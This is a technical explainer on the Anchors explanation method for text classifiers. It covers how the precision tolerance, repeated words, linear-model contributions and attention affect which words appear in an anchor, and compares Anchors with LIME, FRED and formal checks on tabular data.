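None of these searches guarantees a short rule. In *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations*, Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021) point out that the greedy search in Anchors can return a rule that uses a large share of the features even when two would be enough for every input. The classifier with two matching words is an example. They propose an algorithm that also needs only calls to the classifier but guarantees short rules under certain assumptions.

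Their algorithm ranks features by *noise stability*, which measures how often the prediction stays the same after small random changes to the input. For example, a classifier might output yes if two particular words are both present or both missing. If we draw a random altered text and then switch each word between present and missing with probability 10%, the prediction changes when exactly one of the two words switches, which happens 18% of the time. If we hold one of them fixed, only the other can switch, and the prediction changes 10% of the time. Holding any irrelevant word fixed leaves the figure at 18%. Noise stability therefore identifies the right words, even though each word alone has a precision of 0.5.

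The algorithm repeatedly adds the feature that stabilises the prediction most. This is equivalent to following one path through a decision tree that approximates the classifier. The whole tree could be too large to build, but an explanation requires only the path for one input. At the end, the algorithm checks the rule's precision on a random sample and reports a failure if it is below the threshold.

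For all but a chosen fraction of inputs, the algorithm is guaranteed to return a rule that meets the required precision and whose size is at most polynomial in the classifier's average certificate complexity, 1/ε, and 1 divided by the chosen fraction. The average certificate complexity is the number of features needed to guarantee the prediction without exceptions, averaged over all inputs. The limit on rule size does not depend on the total number of features, so adding irrelevant words to a text does not raise it. The number of calls to the classifier is also polynomial, but it does depend on the total number of features.

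This does not contradict the hardness results of Wäldchen and colleagues, because the guarantee is weaker than the one they rule out. Blanc and colleagues compare the rule's size with an average over all inputs, not with the shortest rule for the given input. A polynomial limit can also be much larger than the average, so if a classifier usually needs three words, the theorem does not guarantee a rule of three words, or even of ten.

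The assumptions also fit text awkwardly. The theorem applies to yes-or-no features and inputs drawn uniformly at random. UNK replacement meets the first assumption, since each word is either present or replaced. But a uniformly random input is then a text with about half of its words replaced, while the user wants an explanation for the complete text. For an 11-word review, the complete text is one of 2,048 equally likely inputs. If the algorithm may fail on 5% of them, it can fail on 102, and the complete text may be among those. The final check would normally catch a rule that is not precise enough, but the user would then have no explanation for the complete text.

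## What the tolerance threshold changes

The default tolerance, ε = 0.05, is a convention. With a different tolerance, the same prediction can get a longer rule, a shorter rule, or one with entirely different words.

### Fewer rules qualify as ε falls

Every rule that reaches a precision of 0.95 also reaches 0.90, but some rules that reach 0.90 miss 0.95. Lowering the tolerance ε can therefore remove qualifying rules but never add any, so the length of the shortest qualifying rule stays the same or increases.

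Suppose a review contains twelve different words of praise, each occurring once, and a classifier predicts "positive" if at least six of them are present. If a rule fixes four of these words, the prediction stays positive when at least two of the other eight survive UNK replacement, which happens with probability 247/256, or about 0.965. The same calculation for rules of other lengths gives the shortest rule at each tolerance.

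| ε | Required precision | Shortest rule | Its precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.80 | any 2 words of praise | 0.828 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | any 3 | 0.910 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | any 4 | 0.965 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | any 5 | 0.992 |

The length changes in steps. Any ε between about 0.036 and 0.089 gives four words, so small adjustments often have no effect.

The shortest rule for a strict threshold doesn't have to contain the shortest rule for a loose one. In the ten-word example where the greedy search went wrong, {w3} has a precision of 0.830 and is the shortest rule at ε = 0.2. At ε = 0.05, the shortest rule is {w1, w2}, which doesn't include w3. Users can't see this change from the default search, because ε determines only when it stops, not which word it adds next. With exact precision, it would return {w3} at ε = 0.2, {w3, w4} at 0.1 and {w3, w4, w5} at 0.05. A user who sees w3 in every rule may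 conclude that the explanation is stable, but w3 remains only because the search never removes the first word it adds.

*ReasonX* used tabular data to measure the effect of the threshold, averaging the results over 100 people. The task was to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.

| Required precision | Conditions per rule | Coverage | Precision of the returned rules |
|---|---|---|---|
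| 0.80 | 1.62 | 0.234 | 0.887 |
| 0.90 | 1.72 | 0.225 | 0.893 |
| 0.95 | 2.66 | 0.174 | 0.930 |

Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 barely changed rule length or coverage, probably because many of the rules found at 0.80 already had a precision above 0.90. Raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 added nearly one condition per rule and reduced coverage by almost a quarter. These effects may be larger or smaller for text.

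In the last column, the average precision at the two stricter settings is below the required value, so at least some of the returned rules missed the threshold. Users therefore can't infer a rule's precision from the threshold they set. According to Seldon's documentation, this can happen in Alibi because the software sorts numerical features into a few bins, and sometimes no combination of bins is precise enough. Alibi then returns a rule that doesn't meet the threshold. *ReasonX* used a different package, so this may not be the cause there.

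### How a repeated word drops out of the rule

Lopardo and colleagues found a case in which ε determines whether an important word appears in the anchor. Their model predicts "positive" only if a review contains both "very" and "good". For "Food is very good!", the anchor is {very, good}. But if the review repeats "very" several times, whether the anchor includes "very" depends on ε.

If a word occurs m times and none of its occurrences is in the anchor, UNK replacement removes all of them with probability 2^(−m). At least one survives with probability 1 − 2^(−m). Holding a single occurrence fixed guarantees that the word is present. Since the coin flips are independent, the precision of an anchor A for a model that requires several words is a product:

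Prec(A) = product of (1 − 2^(−m)) over the required words that A leaves out.

With four "very"s and one "good", {good} alone has a precision of 1 − 1/16 = 0.9375. This is below the 0.95 threshold, so the anchor needs both words. With five "very"s, the precision of {good} rises to 1 − 1/32, or about 0.969, and "very" drops out of the anchor. The model still requires "very", and the only change is the extra "very" in the review.

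The break point is B = ⌊log₂(1/ε)⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down. If only one required word is repeated, the anchor includes that word when it occurs at most B times and omits it when it occurs more often.

| ε | Break point B | Precision without the word at B occurrences | At B + 1 occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.750 | 0.875 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 0.875 | 0.938 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 0.938 | 0.969 |
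| 0.01 | 6 | 0.984 | 0.992 |

(If 1/ε is an exact power of two, the word already drops out at B occurrences, because the precision then equals the threshold.)

Halving ε raises the break point by only one, so a stricter threshold helps little when a word is repeated many times. To keep a required word that occurs ten times, ε must be below 0.001. In the short restaurant reviews, words rarely occur more than three times, so the default threshold would seldom cause a required word to be dropped. The Yelp reviews, however, contain words that occur more than ten times.

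When a model requires more words, the factors for the omitted words multiply. Suppose it also requires "tasty", and "very" and "tasty" occur five times each. Leaving out both gives 0.969 × 0.969, or about 0.938, which is below 0.95. The anchor can therefore drop only one of them, and the choice is arbitrary. If "tasty" occurs six times, the product is about 0.954, and {good} alone qualifies. Lopardo and colleagues prove in general (Proposition 5) that the anchor drops the most repeated required words first, as long as the product stays at or above 1 − ε. The proposition's formula for the number of words kept appears to be a misprint, because its product always includes a factor of 1/2 and so could never reach 0.95. The proof uses the actual word counts, as the calculations above do.

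They also tested the prediction by running the default code 100 times. When the number of "very"s in the review rose from four to five, "very" disappeared from the anchor in most runs. Four other reviews, with required words such as "haircut", "daughter" and "better", showed the same pattern.

Whether this is a fault depends on how people read the rule. The rule {good} is accurate for the altered texts, since nearly all of them still contain a "very". But someone who reads it as "if 'good' is present, the model predicts positive" will be wrong about the review "Food is good!", which the model labels negative. The effect also depends on D. If a single coin flip decided whether to remove all copies of "very", the precision of {good} would be 0.5 however many copies there were, and "very" would stay in the anchor.

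### Rules close to the threshold

The break between four and five "very"s is sharp only when precision is computed exactly. Suppose the software instead estimates the precision of {good} from a single sample of 200 altered texts. With four "very"s, the rule should fail, but its estimated precision reaches 0.95 in about 29% of samples. With five, it should pass, but the estimate falls below 0.95 in about 5% of samples.

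Lopardo and colleagues' Proposition 2, the stability result described earlier, protects the selected anchor from such errors if its precision is at least 1 − ε/4, every other qualifying rule of the same length has at most 1 − 3ε/4, and every estimate is off by less than ε/4. At ε = 0.05, these limits are 0.9875, 0.9625 and 0.0125. The search must also raise its threshold by the size of the largest error. If that error is 0.01, the search accepts only rules with an estimate of at least 0.96. The proof then takes three steps:

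1. A rule whose true precision is below 0.95 has an estimate below 0.96, so no unqualified shorter rule can slip in.
2. The correct rule has an estimate of at least 0.9775, so it still qualifies.
3. Its rivals have estimates of at most 0.9725, so it still has the highest.

The higher threshold can also exclude good rules. A rule with a true precision of 0.955 qualifies at ε = 0.05, but with errors of up to 0.01, its estimate can range from 0.945 to 0.965, so the search may reject it and return a longer rule.

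The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. With five "very"s, {good} has a precision of 0.969, below the 0.9875 that the proposition requires. Reaching 0.9875 would take seven. But no other word qualifies alone in this example, so the condition on rival rules holds automatically, and the same proof works as long as every error is below about 0.0093.

All three margins shrink with ε. At ε = 0.01, the estimates must be accurate to within 0.0025, which by Hoeffding's inequality takes 25 times as many samples as accuracy to within 0.0125. A strict threshold can therefore give a less reproducible anchor than a loose one unless the user also increases the number of samples.

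### When almost any rule qualifies

The condition on rival rules in Proposition 2 fails whenever several of the shortest rules have nearly the same precision. This is common when the classifier is very confident.

If the classifier now needs only three of the twelve words of praise in the earlier review, 98.1% of altered texts keep enough of them even with no words held fixed. Holding an irrelevant word such as "the" fixed does not change this, so {the} also has a precision of 0.981. Holding a word of praise fixed raises the precision to 0.994. At ε = 0.05, all 133 one-word rules qualify, and 121 of them use a word that the classifier ignores.

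In this case, the precision threshold doesn't restrict the choice. Exhaustive Anchors takes the most precise of the shortest rules, so it would still pick one of the twelve words of praise, at random. A search that didn't filter by precision at the end could return any of the 133. Its slack η of 0.15 is far larger than the difference of 0.013 between a useful word and a useless one. Lopardo and colleagues report that on such easy predictions, the official code's anchors are a poorer match for the words their theory predicts.

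In an experiment with a linear model, anchors became longer as a growing amount was subtracted from the model's score, bringing the total closer to the cutoff. An anchor's length therefore partly measures how far the score is from the cutoff, and a one-word anchor does not show that the model relied on only one word.

In the extreme case, Alibi returns an empty anchor, which Seldon says can be typical of very imbalanced data sets. A plausible example is a moderation model that labels nearly all posts as acceptable. It may label a post acceptable because the post contains no abusive words, and replacing words with UNK can't add any. Almost every altered version then keeps the label, and no word in the post accounts for it.

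Lowering ε can make the threshold useful again. An irrelevant word has the same precision as the empty rule under UNK replacement, so it stops qualifying once ε is below the empty rule's failure rate, which is about 0.019 in the example. At ε = 0.01, only the twelve words of praise qualify as one-word rules, and at ε = 0.005, the shortest qualifying rule contains two of them.

### Why a precision below 1 guarantees so little

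Any tolerance ε above zero allows some exceptions. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* that this can greatly affect what a user may safely conclude.

In this setup, the user knows only that the model belongs to a certain class, such as decision trees. Learning the prediction for one input rules out every model in the class that gives a different prediction there. Learning that a rule has a precision of, say, 0.95 rules out every model for which the rule has some other precision. The explanation is *informative* if learning the precision also limits the model's possible predictions on other inputs. More exactly, for a large enough random sample of inputs, there must be a positive probability that the explanation rules out some pattern of predictions on the sample that was possible before.

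For decision trees of unlimited depth on numerical data, anchors with a precision strictly between 0 and 1 are never informative in this sense. The proof constructs a tree that fits any pattern of predictions. Suppose a rule has a precision of 0.95, and the user asks whether the model could give the opposite class on 1,000 other inputs that satisfy the rule. A deep enough tree can isolate each of these inputs in a tiny box and assign the opposite class there. Because the inputs come from a continuous distribution, the boxes can be small enough that they total less than 5% of the cases the rule covers. The tree then assigns the opposite class in one more region, which brings the failure rate to exactly 5%, and keeps the original class everywhere else. This tree is consistent with the prediction and the anchor, but the rule fails on all 1,000 inputs.

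The same construction works at a precision of 0.9999, with smaller boxes. It doesn't work at a precision of exactly 1, because there are no failures to distribute, and such anchors are informative. The construction also doesn't work if the user knows a limit on the tree's depth, because a tree of depth K has at most 2^K leaves and can't isolate arbitrarily many inputs. Günther and colleagues extend the negative result to any finite number of non-overlapping anchors, so collecting more of them doesn't help.

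The theorem is about certainty and doesn't change the ordinary meaning of precision. If the next input is drawn at random from the same distribution and satisfies the rule, the model gives the stated class with probability 0.95. Günther and colleagues leave conclusions that hold only with high probability to future research, and they accept that anchors can be useful for exploring data or finding bugs. They are concerned about high-stakes decisions, where a person might rely on the rule for one particular case. The tree in the proof is also contrived, with its exceptions placed at exactly the inputs the user examines. There is no reason to expect this in a trained model, but the anchor alone doesn't rule it out.

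The result does not carry over directly to text, which Günther and colleagues also leave for later work. UNK replacement produces a finite number of altered texts, so exceptions can't be arbitrarily small. With seven free words, at most six of the 128 altered texts can be exceptions to a rule with a precision of at least 0.95, so the anchor does rule something out. With 130 free words, the rule can fail on almost 7 × 10^37 texts, so every altered text a user could ever check might be an exception. For long texts, the situation in practice is therefore much the same as in the theorem.

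Even with ε set to 0, a user who can only sample altered texts can't confirm that a rule never fails. If 1,000 altered texts all keep their class, the user can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%.

### Choosing and reporting a threshold

Running the method at several tolerances, such as 0.2, 0.05 and 0.01, shows whether the threshold affects the anchor. A single run at the default setting can't show this. If the anchor grows by a word or two at each step, the threshold is affecting it. If a one-word anchor stays the same down to 0.01, either that word has a very strong effect on the prediction or almost any deletion leaves the prediction unchanged.

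Alibi stores the precision and coverage of the partial anchors that the search passed through, along with the final anchor, so one run at a strict threshold shows roughly where the default search would have stopped at looser ones. That run doesn't show rules outside the search path, such as {w1, w2} in the ten-word example, but a wider beam or a few different random seeds might find them.

The estimated precision should appear next to the rule, along with ε and the method of altering the text. The estimate is more useful than "at least 0.95" because 0.951 and 0.999 justify different levels of trust, and because the software sometimes returns a rule that did not meet the threshold. Seldon's *alibi.explainers.anchors.anchor_base module* includes a flag for whether the rule met it.

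The reader can compare this number with the precision of the empty rule. Estimating that precision takes only a few hundred altered copies of the text, with no words held fixed, and a count of how often the class stays the same. In the review with twelve words of praise, the classifier that needs six of them has an empty-rule precision of 0.613, and a four-word anchor raises it to 0.965. For the classifier that needs only three, a one-word anchor raises the precision from 0.981 to 0.994. The second anchor is shorter and more precise, but the reader learns little from it because the class rarely changes even when no words are fixed.

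Repeated words need a separate check because the empty rule doesn't reveal them. If a word occurs five or more times and is missing from the anchor, the user can delete every occurrence and run the classifier once on the remaining text. In the review with five "very"s and one "good", deleting the "very"s changes the prediction to negative, even though {good} has a precision of 0.969.

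## Which words the shortest rule contains

A rule can meet the precision threshold and still contain odd words. Checking for this requires a classifier whose important words are already known. Lopardo and colleagues therefore built most of their theory on classifiers that apply fixed word rules and on linear models. If Anchors chose strange words for these classifiers, there would be little reason to trust its rules for a large network.

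### Word counts as input

These classifiers read a text through TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which turns it into one number per vocabulary word. For word j, the number is m_j × v_j, where m_j is how often the word occurs in the text and

v_j = ln((N + 1) / (N_j + 1)) + 1.

N is the number of documents in the training collection, and N_j is the number that contain the word. The factor v_j, the inverse document frequency, gives rare words more weight. In a collection of 1,000 reviews, v_j is 1 for a word found in every review, about 1.7 for a word in half of them, and about 7.2 for a word in only one.

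The vocabulary is set during training and does not include UNK, so replacing a word with UNK has the same effect as deleting it. Word order makes no difference, so a rule's precision depends only on how many occurrences of each word the rule holds fixed.

### Words the model ignores

Exhaustive Anchors never selects a word that the model does not use (Proposition 4 in the same paper). Suppose the selected anchor A contained such a word, and let A′ be A without it. The coin flips for this word cannot change the class and are independent of all the other flips, so A′ has the same precision as A. A′ therefore also meets the threshold and is shorter, which contradicts the choice of A as a shortest rule.

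The proof does not cover the case where A consists only of ignored words. A′ is then the empty rule, which does not count as an anchor. In the earlier moderation example, if every altered version of a harmless post keeps its label, every rule has a precision of 1, and exhaustive Anchors picks one word at random. The proposition needs the extra condition that the empty rule's precision is below the threshold.

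This guarantee does not hold for the default code. Lopardo and colleagues gave the word "indie" a coefficient of zero in a logistic model, a linear model that converts its score into a probability. They ran the code 100 times on one text, and "indie" appeared in four of the ten most frequent anchors. They say similar examples are easy to construct.

Lopardo and colleagues suspect that the search procedure is entirely responsible for these violations, but sampling noise must be part of the explanation, because they also note that empirical Anchors, which checks every rule, can violate the proposition. The greedy search could still contribute. Suppose {great} has a precision of 0.90, and adding "tasty" would raise it to 0.96, while adding "indie" would leave it at 0.90. The difference of 0.06 is well within a slack η of 0.15, so a lucky sample can lead the search to add "indie", and the search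 never removes a word.

### Two routes to the same class

Some models return "positive" for either of two combinations of words. In the earlier example, the classifier returns "positive" if a review contains "good" or contains both "not" and "bad", and the review being explained contains all three words. Proposition 8 states that exhaustive Anchors then selects {good} for any tolerance above zero.

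The rules {good} and {not, bad} both have a precision of 1, as calculated earlier, but {good} is shorter, and no other single word has a precision of 1. Lopardo and colleagues ran the default code 100 times on each of four reviews with two such rules, and it returned the shorter one every time.

The rule is correct, but it leaves out the route through "not" and "bad". Lopardo and Garreau ran the code on the same review with a simpler classifier that checks only for "good", and the anchor was again {good}. The anchors therefore don't show that the two models disagree about a review that says only "not bad". LIME does show a difference, because for the model with two routes it gives "not" and "bad" equal positive weights and "good" a larger one.

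If both routes to a prediction have the same length, chance determines which one the reader sees. For example, if a model accepts any text that contains both "not" and "bad", or both "very" and "good", then {not, bad} and {very, good} each have a precision of 1. Repeating a word can break the tie. If the text contains four "very"s, {good} alone has a precision of about 0.953, so it is the shortest rule if that meets the threshold.

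### The order of words in a linear model

A linear classifier multiplies each TF-IDF value by a coefficient λ_j, adds the results to an intercept λ₀, and predicts "positive" if the resulting score is above 0. Each occurrence of word j adds c_j = λ_j × v_j, the word's contribution, to the score. A rare word with a coefficient of 0.6 and a v_j of 5 contributes 3, more than a common word with a coefficient of 1 and a v_j of 2.

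Under UNK replacement, a free occurrence of word j stays with probability 1/2. It adds c_j/2 to the score on average and c_j²/4 to the variance. A fixed occurrence adds the full c_j and no variance. If the anchor fixes a_j of the m_j occurrences of each word, then

mean = λ₀ + ½ Σ c_j (m_j + a_j)

variance = ¼ Σ c_j² (m_j − a_j)

Prec(A) ≈ Φ(mean / √variance),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. This is the approximation described earlier for linear models. Proposition 6 bounds its error for anchors that cover at most half the text, provided every word in the text has a nonzero contribution.

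Fixing one more occurrence of a word with a positive contribution c raises the mean by c/2 and lowers the variance by c²/4. As long as the mean is positive, both changes raise the approximate precision, and both are larger for a larger c. Proposition 7 extends this to the whole rule, under three conditions:

1. No two words have the same contribution.
2. At least one contribution is positive.
3. The intercept λ₀ is above −γ/2, where γ is the score of the full text.

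The condition on the intercept keeps the mean positive. With no words fixed, the mean is (λ₀ + γ)/2, which is more than γ/4 under this condition.

If exhaustive Anchors uses the normal approximation instead of exact precision, it selects only words with positive contributions. It adds every occurrence of the word with the largest contribution, then every occurrence of the word with the next largest, and so on until the rule meets the threshold.

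One step of the proof fails for very confident predictions. Freeing a negative word raises both the mean and the variance of the score, and the higher variance can lower the approximate precision. Exact precision cannot fall, because removing a negative word only raises the score.

A direct argument with exact precision avoids this problem and needs no condition on the intercept. Suppose "tasty" contributes more than "fresh", and two rules are identical except that one fixes "tasty" and the other fixes "fresh". We can use the same coin flips for all the other words in both cases, and a single flip for whichever of the two words is free. If that flip keeps the free word, both altered texts contain both words and have the same score. If it removes the free word, the text with "tasty" has the higher score. Replacing a fixed word with one that contributes more therefore never lowers the precision.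 Repeating this swap shows that a rule fixing the k occurrences with the largest contributions is at least as precise as any other rule fixing k occurrences. There is therefore always a shortest rule made up of top-ranked words, although other rules can tie with it.

### A review with five words

Suppose a review contains "superb", "tasty", "fresh", "cheap" and "cold", with contributions of 3, 2, 1, 1 and −4. With no intercept, the score is 3 and the prediction is "positive".

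When the rule is {superb}, half of the altered texts lack "cold", and all of these are positive. In the other half, "superb" and "cold" add up to −1, so the remaining words must add more than 1 for the text to be positive. Five of their eight combinations do. The precision of {superb} is therefore 1/2 + 1/2 × 5/8 = 0.8125.

| Rule | Exact precision | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|
| {cold} | 0.3125 | 0.398 |
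| {fresh} or {cheap} | 0.6875 | 0.767 |
| {tasty} | 0.75 | 0.832 |
| {superb} | 0.8125 | 0.900 |
| {superb, fresh} | 0.875 | 0.937 |
| {superb, tasty} | 1 | 0.970 |

At the default threshold of 0.95, the rule is {superb, tasty}. Even if "cold" is the only other word left, the score is 3 + 2 − 4 = 1. The approximation is off by up to 0.09 for a text this short, but it ranks the rules correctly.

The rule leaves out "cold", the word with the strongest effect on the score. This follows from the objective, because fixing "cold" makes the prediction less likely to hold. As a result, readers can't tell from the rule which word influenced the model most.

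### Tests on trained models

Lopardo and colleagues trained logistic models on restaurant, Yelp and IMDB film reviews, with accuracies between 85% and 88%. They ran the default code ten times on each review that the model classified as positive. They used the Jaccard index to compare each anchor with the same number of words that ranked highest by contribution. They did the same for neural networks with accuracies around 90%, using the gradient in place of the coefficients.

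| Model | Reviews | Restaurant | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | all | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Logistic | probability below 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| Logistic | probability below 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| 3-layer network | all | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 3-layer network | probability below 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| 10-layer network | all | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| 10-layer network | probability below 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
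| 20-layer network | all | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| 20-layer network | probability below 0.75 | – | – | 0.74 |

The overlap is lower for confident predictions because many equally short rules meet the precision threshold, and the code picks among them more or less at random. When a prediction is near the decision boundary, only a few rules qualify, and they have to include the strongest words.

Lopardo and colleagues take these figures as confirmation of Proposition 7, which seems fair for the less confident predictions. An overlap of 0.35 on all Yelp reviews is still far above chance, since a word drawn at random from a review with 89 distinct words would match the top word about 1% of the time. But at that level of overlap, users who explain long, clearly positive reviews often get words from further down the ranking.

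The earlier experiment in which anchors grew as the model's score fell also directly tested the order in which words are added, and the order was as predicted. When two words had similar contributions, such as "great" (207) and "amazing" (192) in one model, the code included them about equally often.

### A shortcut through the gradient

For a neural network, which has no single coefficient for each word, the gradient gives the rate at which the output changes as a word's TF-IDF value rises. Deleting one occurrence of the word lowers that value by v_j, so the output changes by roughly the gradient times v_j. Lopardo and colleagues ranked words for the networks by this product.

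They had expected to need the gradient times the word's full TF-IDF value, which also counts repetitions, and they call the result surprising. It follows from the sampling, which randomly decides whether to replace each occurrence of a word with UNK, separately from the others, so the effect of a single occurrence is what matters.

The ranking could be used to find an anchor faster. One could compute the gradient once, add words in order of the product, and stop when the rule meets the threshold. The search would then estimate the precision of only one rule per length, instead of one for every candidate word. This shortcut requires the model's gradient and the inverse document frequencies, so it doesn't work for a black box.

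Lopardo and colleagues conjecture that this works for any differentiable classifier. I would be cautious about that, because a gradient describes small changes near the full text, while UNK replacement removes about half the words, and a network may not be close to linear over that range. The evidence for the conjecture is the overlap in the table, which is between 0.45 and 0.76 when all reviews are included.

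### How LIME's choice differs

LIME also does well on linear models, but it ranks words differently. According to *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, its weight for a word is roughly proportional to the word's coefficient times its full TF-IDF value. This is because LIME deletes all copies of a word together and so measures their combined effect. If "tasty" occurred five times in the review above, the LIME weights of "tasty" and "superb" would be in a ratio of about 10 to 3, but Anchors would still fix "superb" first.

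LIME also reports words that count against the prediction. Lopardo and Garreau tested a logistic model with a coefficient of 5 for "good", −1 for "love" and 0 for everything else. LIME gave weights to both words, while the anchor contained only "good".

They also measured how well each method recovers the most important words of logistic models. Anchors scored an average Jaccard index of 0.67 on restaurant reviews, 0.29 on Yelp and 0.22 on IMDB. LIME did better and took less time. Their ranking of the models' most important words counts repetitions, which favours LIME. In the later test, which ranked words by the contribution of a single occurrence, Anchors scored 0.69, 0.35 and 0.32. The improvement is in the direction the theory predicts, but it is weak evidence because the two tests were separate.

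Someone who wants a ranked list of influential words should probably use LIME. An anchor shows how many of those words are enough to keep the prediction, which LIME's list does not show.

### FRED and the smallest set to remove

*Faithful and Robust Local Interpretability for Textual Predictions* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2023) proposes FRED, which looks for the smallest set of words whose removal lowers the model's average output by a required share (15% by default), rather than the shortest set that preserves the prediction. FRED averages over altered texts in which each word is changed with probability 1/2.

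For a linear model, FRED chooses words in the same order as Anchors. Removing an occurrence with contribution c lowers the average score by c/2, so FRED chooses the words with the largest contributions first and leaves out those with negative contributions. In the five-word review, removing "superb" lowers the average score from 1.5 to 0.

Anchors and FRED can give different explanations for a model that applies fixed word rules. Suppose the model's prediction requires both "very" and "good", and a review contains "very" four times and "good" once. The anchor is {very, good}, because the prediction needs both words. FRED returns {good}, because removing its single occurrence is enough to change the prediction.

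However, FRED does not automatically reveal a second route to a positive prediction. In the model that accepts either "good" or both "not" and "bad", 62.5% of the altered texts are positive when each word occurs once. Removing "good" lowers this to 25%, a relative drop of 60%, so {good} easily passes the default threshold. FRED would add "not" or "bad" only if the required drop were above 60%.

The paper also compares the methods on RoBERTa, a language model closely related to BERT. Its *sufficiency* score is the drop in confidence when only the explanation's words remain, so lower is better. Its *comprehensiveness* score is the drop when those words are removed, so higher is better. On restaurant reviews, the results were almost the same:

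| Method | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 0.509 | 0.538 |
| FRED | 0.517 | 0.548 |
| LIME | 0.527 | 0.528 |

Anchors was best at preserving the prediction and FRED was best at changing it, as their objectives would suggest, but the standard deviations are about 0.5, so the differences mean little. On the longer IMDB reviews, FRED had a much better sufficiency score than Anchors (0.201 compared with 0.463, where lower is better). FRED's explanations used nearly twice as many words, which accounts for some of the gap, but LIME also scored better than Anchors, at 0.348, with about the same number of words.

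A rule with a precision of 0.95 can still have a sufficiency score of around 0.5. The sufficiency score comes from a single text in which every word outside the rule is masked. UNK replacement almost never produces that text for a long review, so it has almost no effect on the rule's precision.

### What remains unproved for transformers

Many current text classifiers are transformers, which use *attention* to weight each token (a word or part of a word) relative to the others. The results for linear models do not apply directly to transformers.

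When a classifier uses attention, replacing a word with UNK differs from deleting it, because UNK receives attention too. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) derives LIME's weights for a classifier with a single attention layer. Each weight is approximately proportional to the difference between what the word adds to the output and what UNK adds in its place. The choice of replacement token therefore affects the explanation.

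The other reason is that a transformer's score is not a sum of separate word contributions. In *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) prove that a single-layer transformer cannot represent such a sum, apart from trivial cases. Attention weights add up to 1, so the layer computes a weighted average. If a text is just one word repeated, the average is the same for two copies as for ten, whereas a sum would keep growing. The proof leaves out word positions, but their experiments on practical models that include them support the same conclusion.

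This does not rule out a simple ordering of words, because an anchor depends only on the predicted class. Take the 2024 classifier with a single attention head, meaning one set of attention weights. Its score is

(Σ g_t u_t) / (Σ g_t),

where g_t is the positive, unnormalised attention to position t, and u_t is the effect of the token there on the output. The denominator is always positive, so the prediction is "positive" exactly when Σ g_t u_t is above 0. That is a sum with one term per position. If words and tokens coincide, the coin-flip argument for linear models applies again, with a word's contribution equal to its own term minus the term for UNK in the same position. Some shortest rule then consists of the top-ranked words.

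With several heads, each head has its own denominator, so the argument fails. With additional layers, the effect of a word also depends on which other words remain. Lopardo and colleagues left Anchors on attention models to future work in 2024, and there still seems to be no counterpart of Proposition 7 for realistic transformers. Proposition 4 holds for them under UNK replacement but is of little use, because hardly any word has exactly zero effect on a transformer.

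*Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens* (2025) proves that a simple attention classifier learns to select the tokens most strongly associated with the labels in its training data. Such a model would make a good test for Anchors because its important words are known in advance. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) studies minimal sufficient sets for networks that process each feature separately and add the results. These networks are more flexible than linear models, but they lack the interactions between words that make transformers difficult to explain.

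*LAMP* (2025) runs the official Anchors package on language models, but it scores explanations by how well they predict the model's probabilities on altered texts. A good score would not show that the anchor contains the words the model relied on.

Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, avoid the search by training a network to mark a sufficient set of features along with each prediction. During training, the network also classifies a copy of the input in which only the marked features keep their values. It incurs one penalty if the class changes and another for marking many features. Marking features this way is much faster than searching afterwards, but the length of the explanation depends on how the developer weights the two penalties, and the marked set is not guaranteed to be the shortest.

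## How anchors fare in formal checks and in tests with people

The precision reported with an anchor is an estimate from sampled texts. Someone who can inspect the model can sometimes check the rule against every possible input. Researchers have done this several times, but only on tabular data, where each input is a row, such as a loan application, and an anchor fixes the values in some columns. Most tests with people also use tables, though a few include text.

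### Searching for a single exception

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, checked anchors for boosted trees, which add up the scores of many small decision trees. They translated each model into logical formulas and used a solver to search for an input that satisfies the anchor but gets a different class. An anchor fails the check if the solver finds such an input, and has no exceptions if the solver proves that there is none.

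In a toy example, a model sorts animals into classes. It classifies a pit viper as a reptile, and the anchor for this prediction is {no hair, no milk, no teeth, no fins}. A toad in the same data set also meets these four conditions, but the model classifies it as an amphibian. A rule without exceptions needs six conditions: no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail.

Two of the anchor's four conditions concern hair and teeth, which the model doesn't use. This can happen because, for tables, Anchors fills the columns that the anchor doesn't fix with values from real rows. Animals without hair differ from other animals in many ways, so fixing "no hair" also changes the values in columns that the model does use. The word "refund" could enter a text anchor in the same way when a language model fills the blanks.

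For the main experiment, Ignatiev and colleagues trained models on five tabular data sets and explained the models' predictions for every distinct row, between 778 and 5,579 per data set.

| Data set (tabular) | Anchors that failed | LIME explanations that failed | Mean anchor length | Mean length of the shortest rule without exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (adult) | 80.5% | 61.3% | 2.8 | 3.9 |
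| Loans (lending) | 3.0% | 24.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Recidivism | 99.4% | 94.1% | 3.3 | 5.5 |
| Reoffending scores (compas) | 84.4% | 71.9% | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| German credit | 99.7% | 85.3% | 2.2 | 6.3 |

LIME failed less often than Anchors on four of the five data sets, but the comparison favours LIME. LIME requires the user to set the number of features in an explanation, and the experiment set it to the length of a rule without exceptions. Anchors determines the length of its rules itself, and they were usually shorter.

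Based on this line of work, Marques-Silva (2023) argues in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* that the feature sets from methods like Anchors are mostly not sufficient for the prediction, and that they can mislead people by leaving out critical features.

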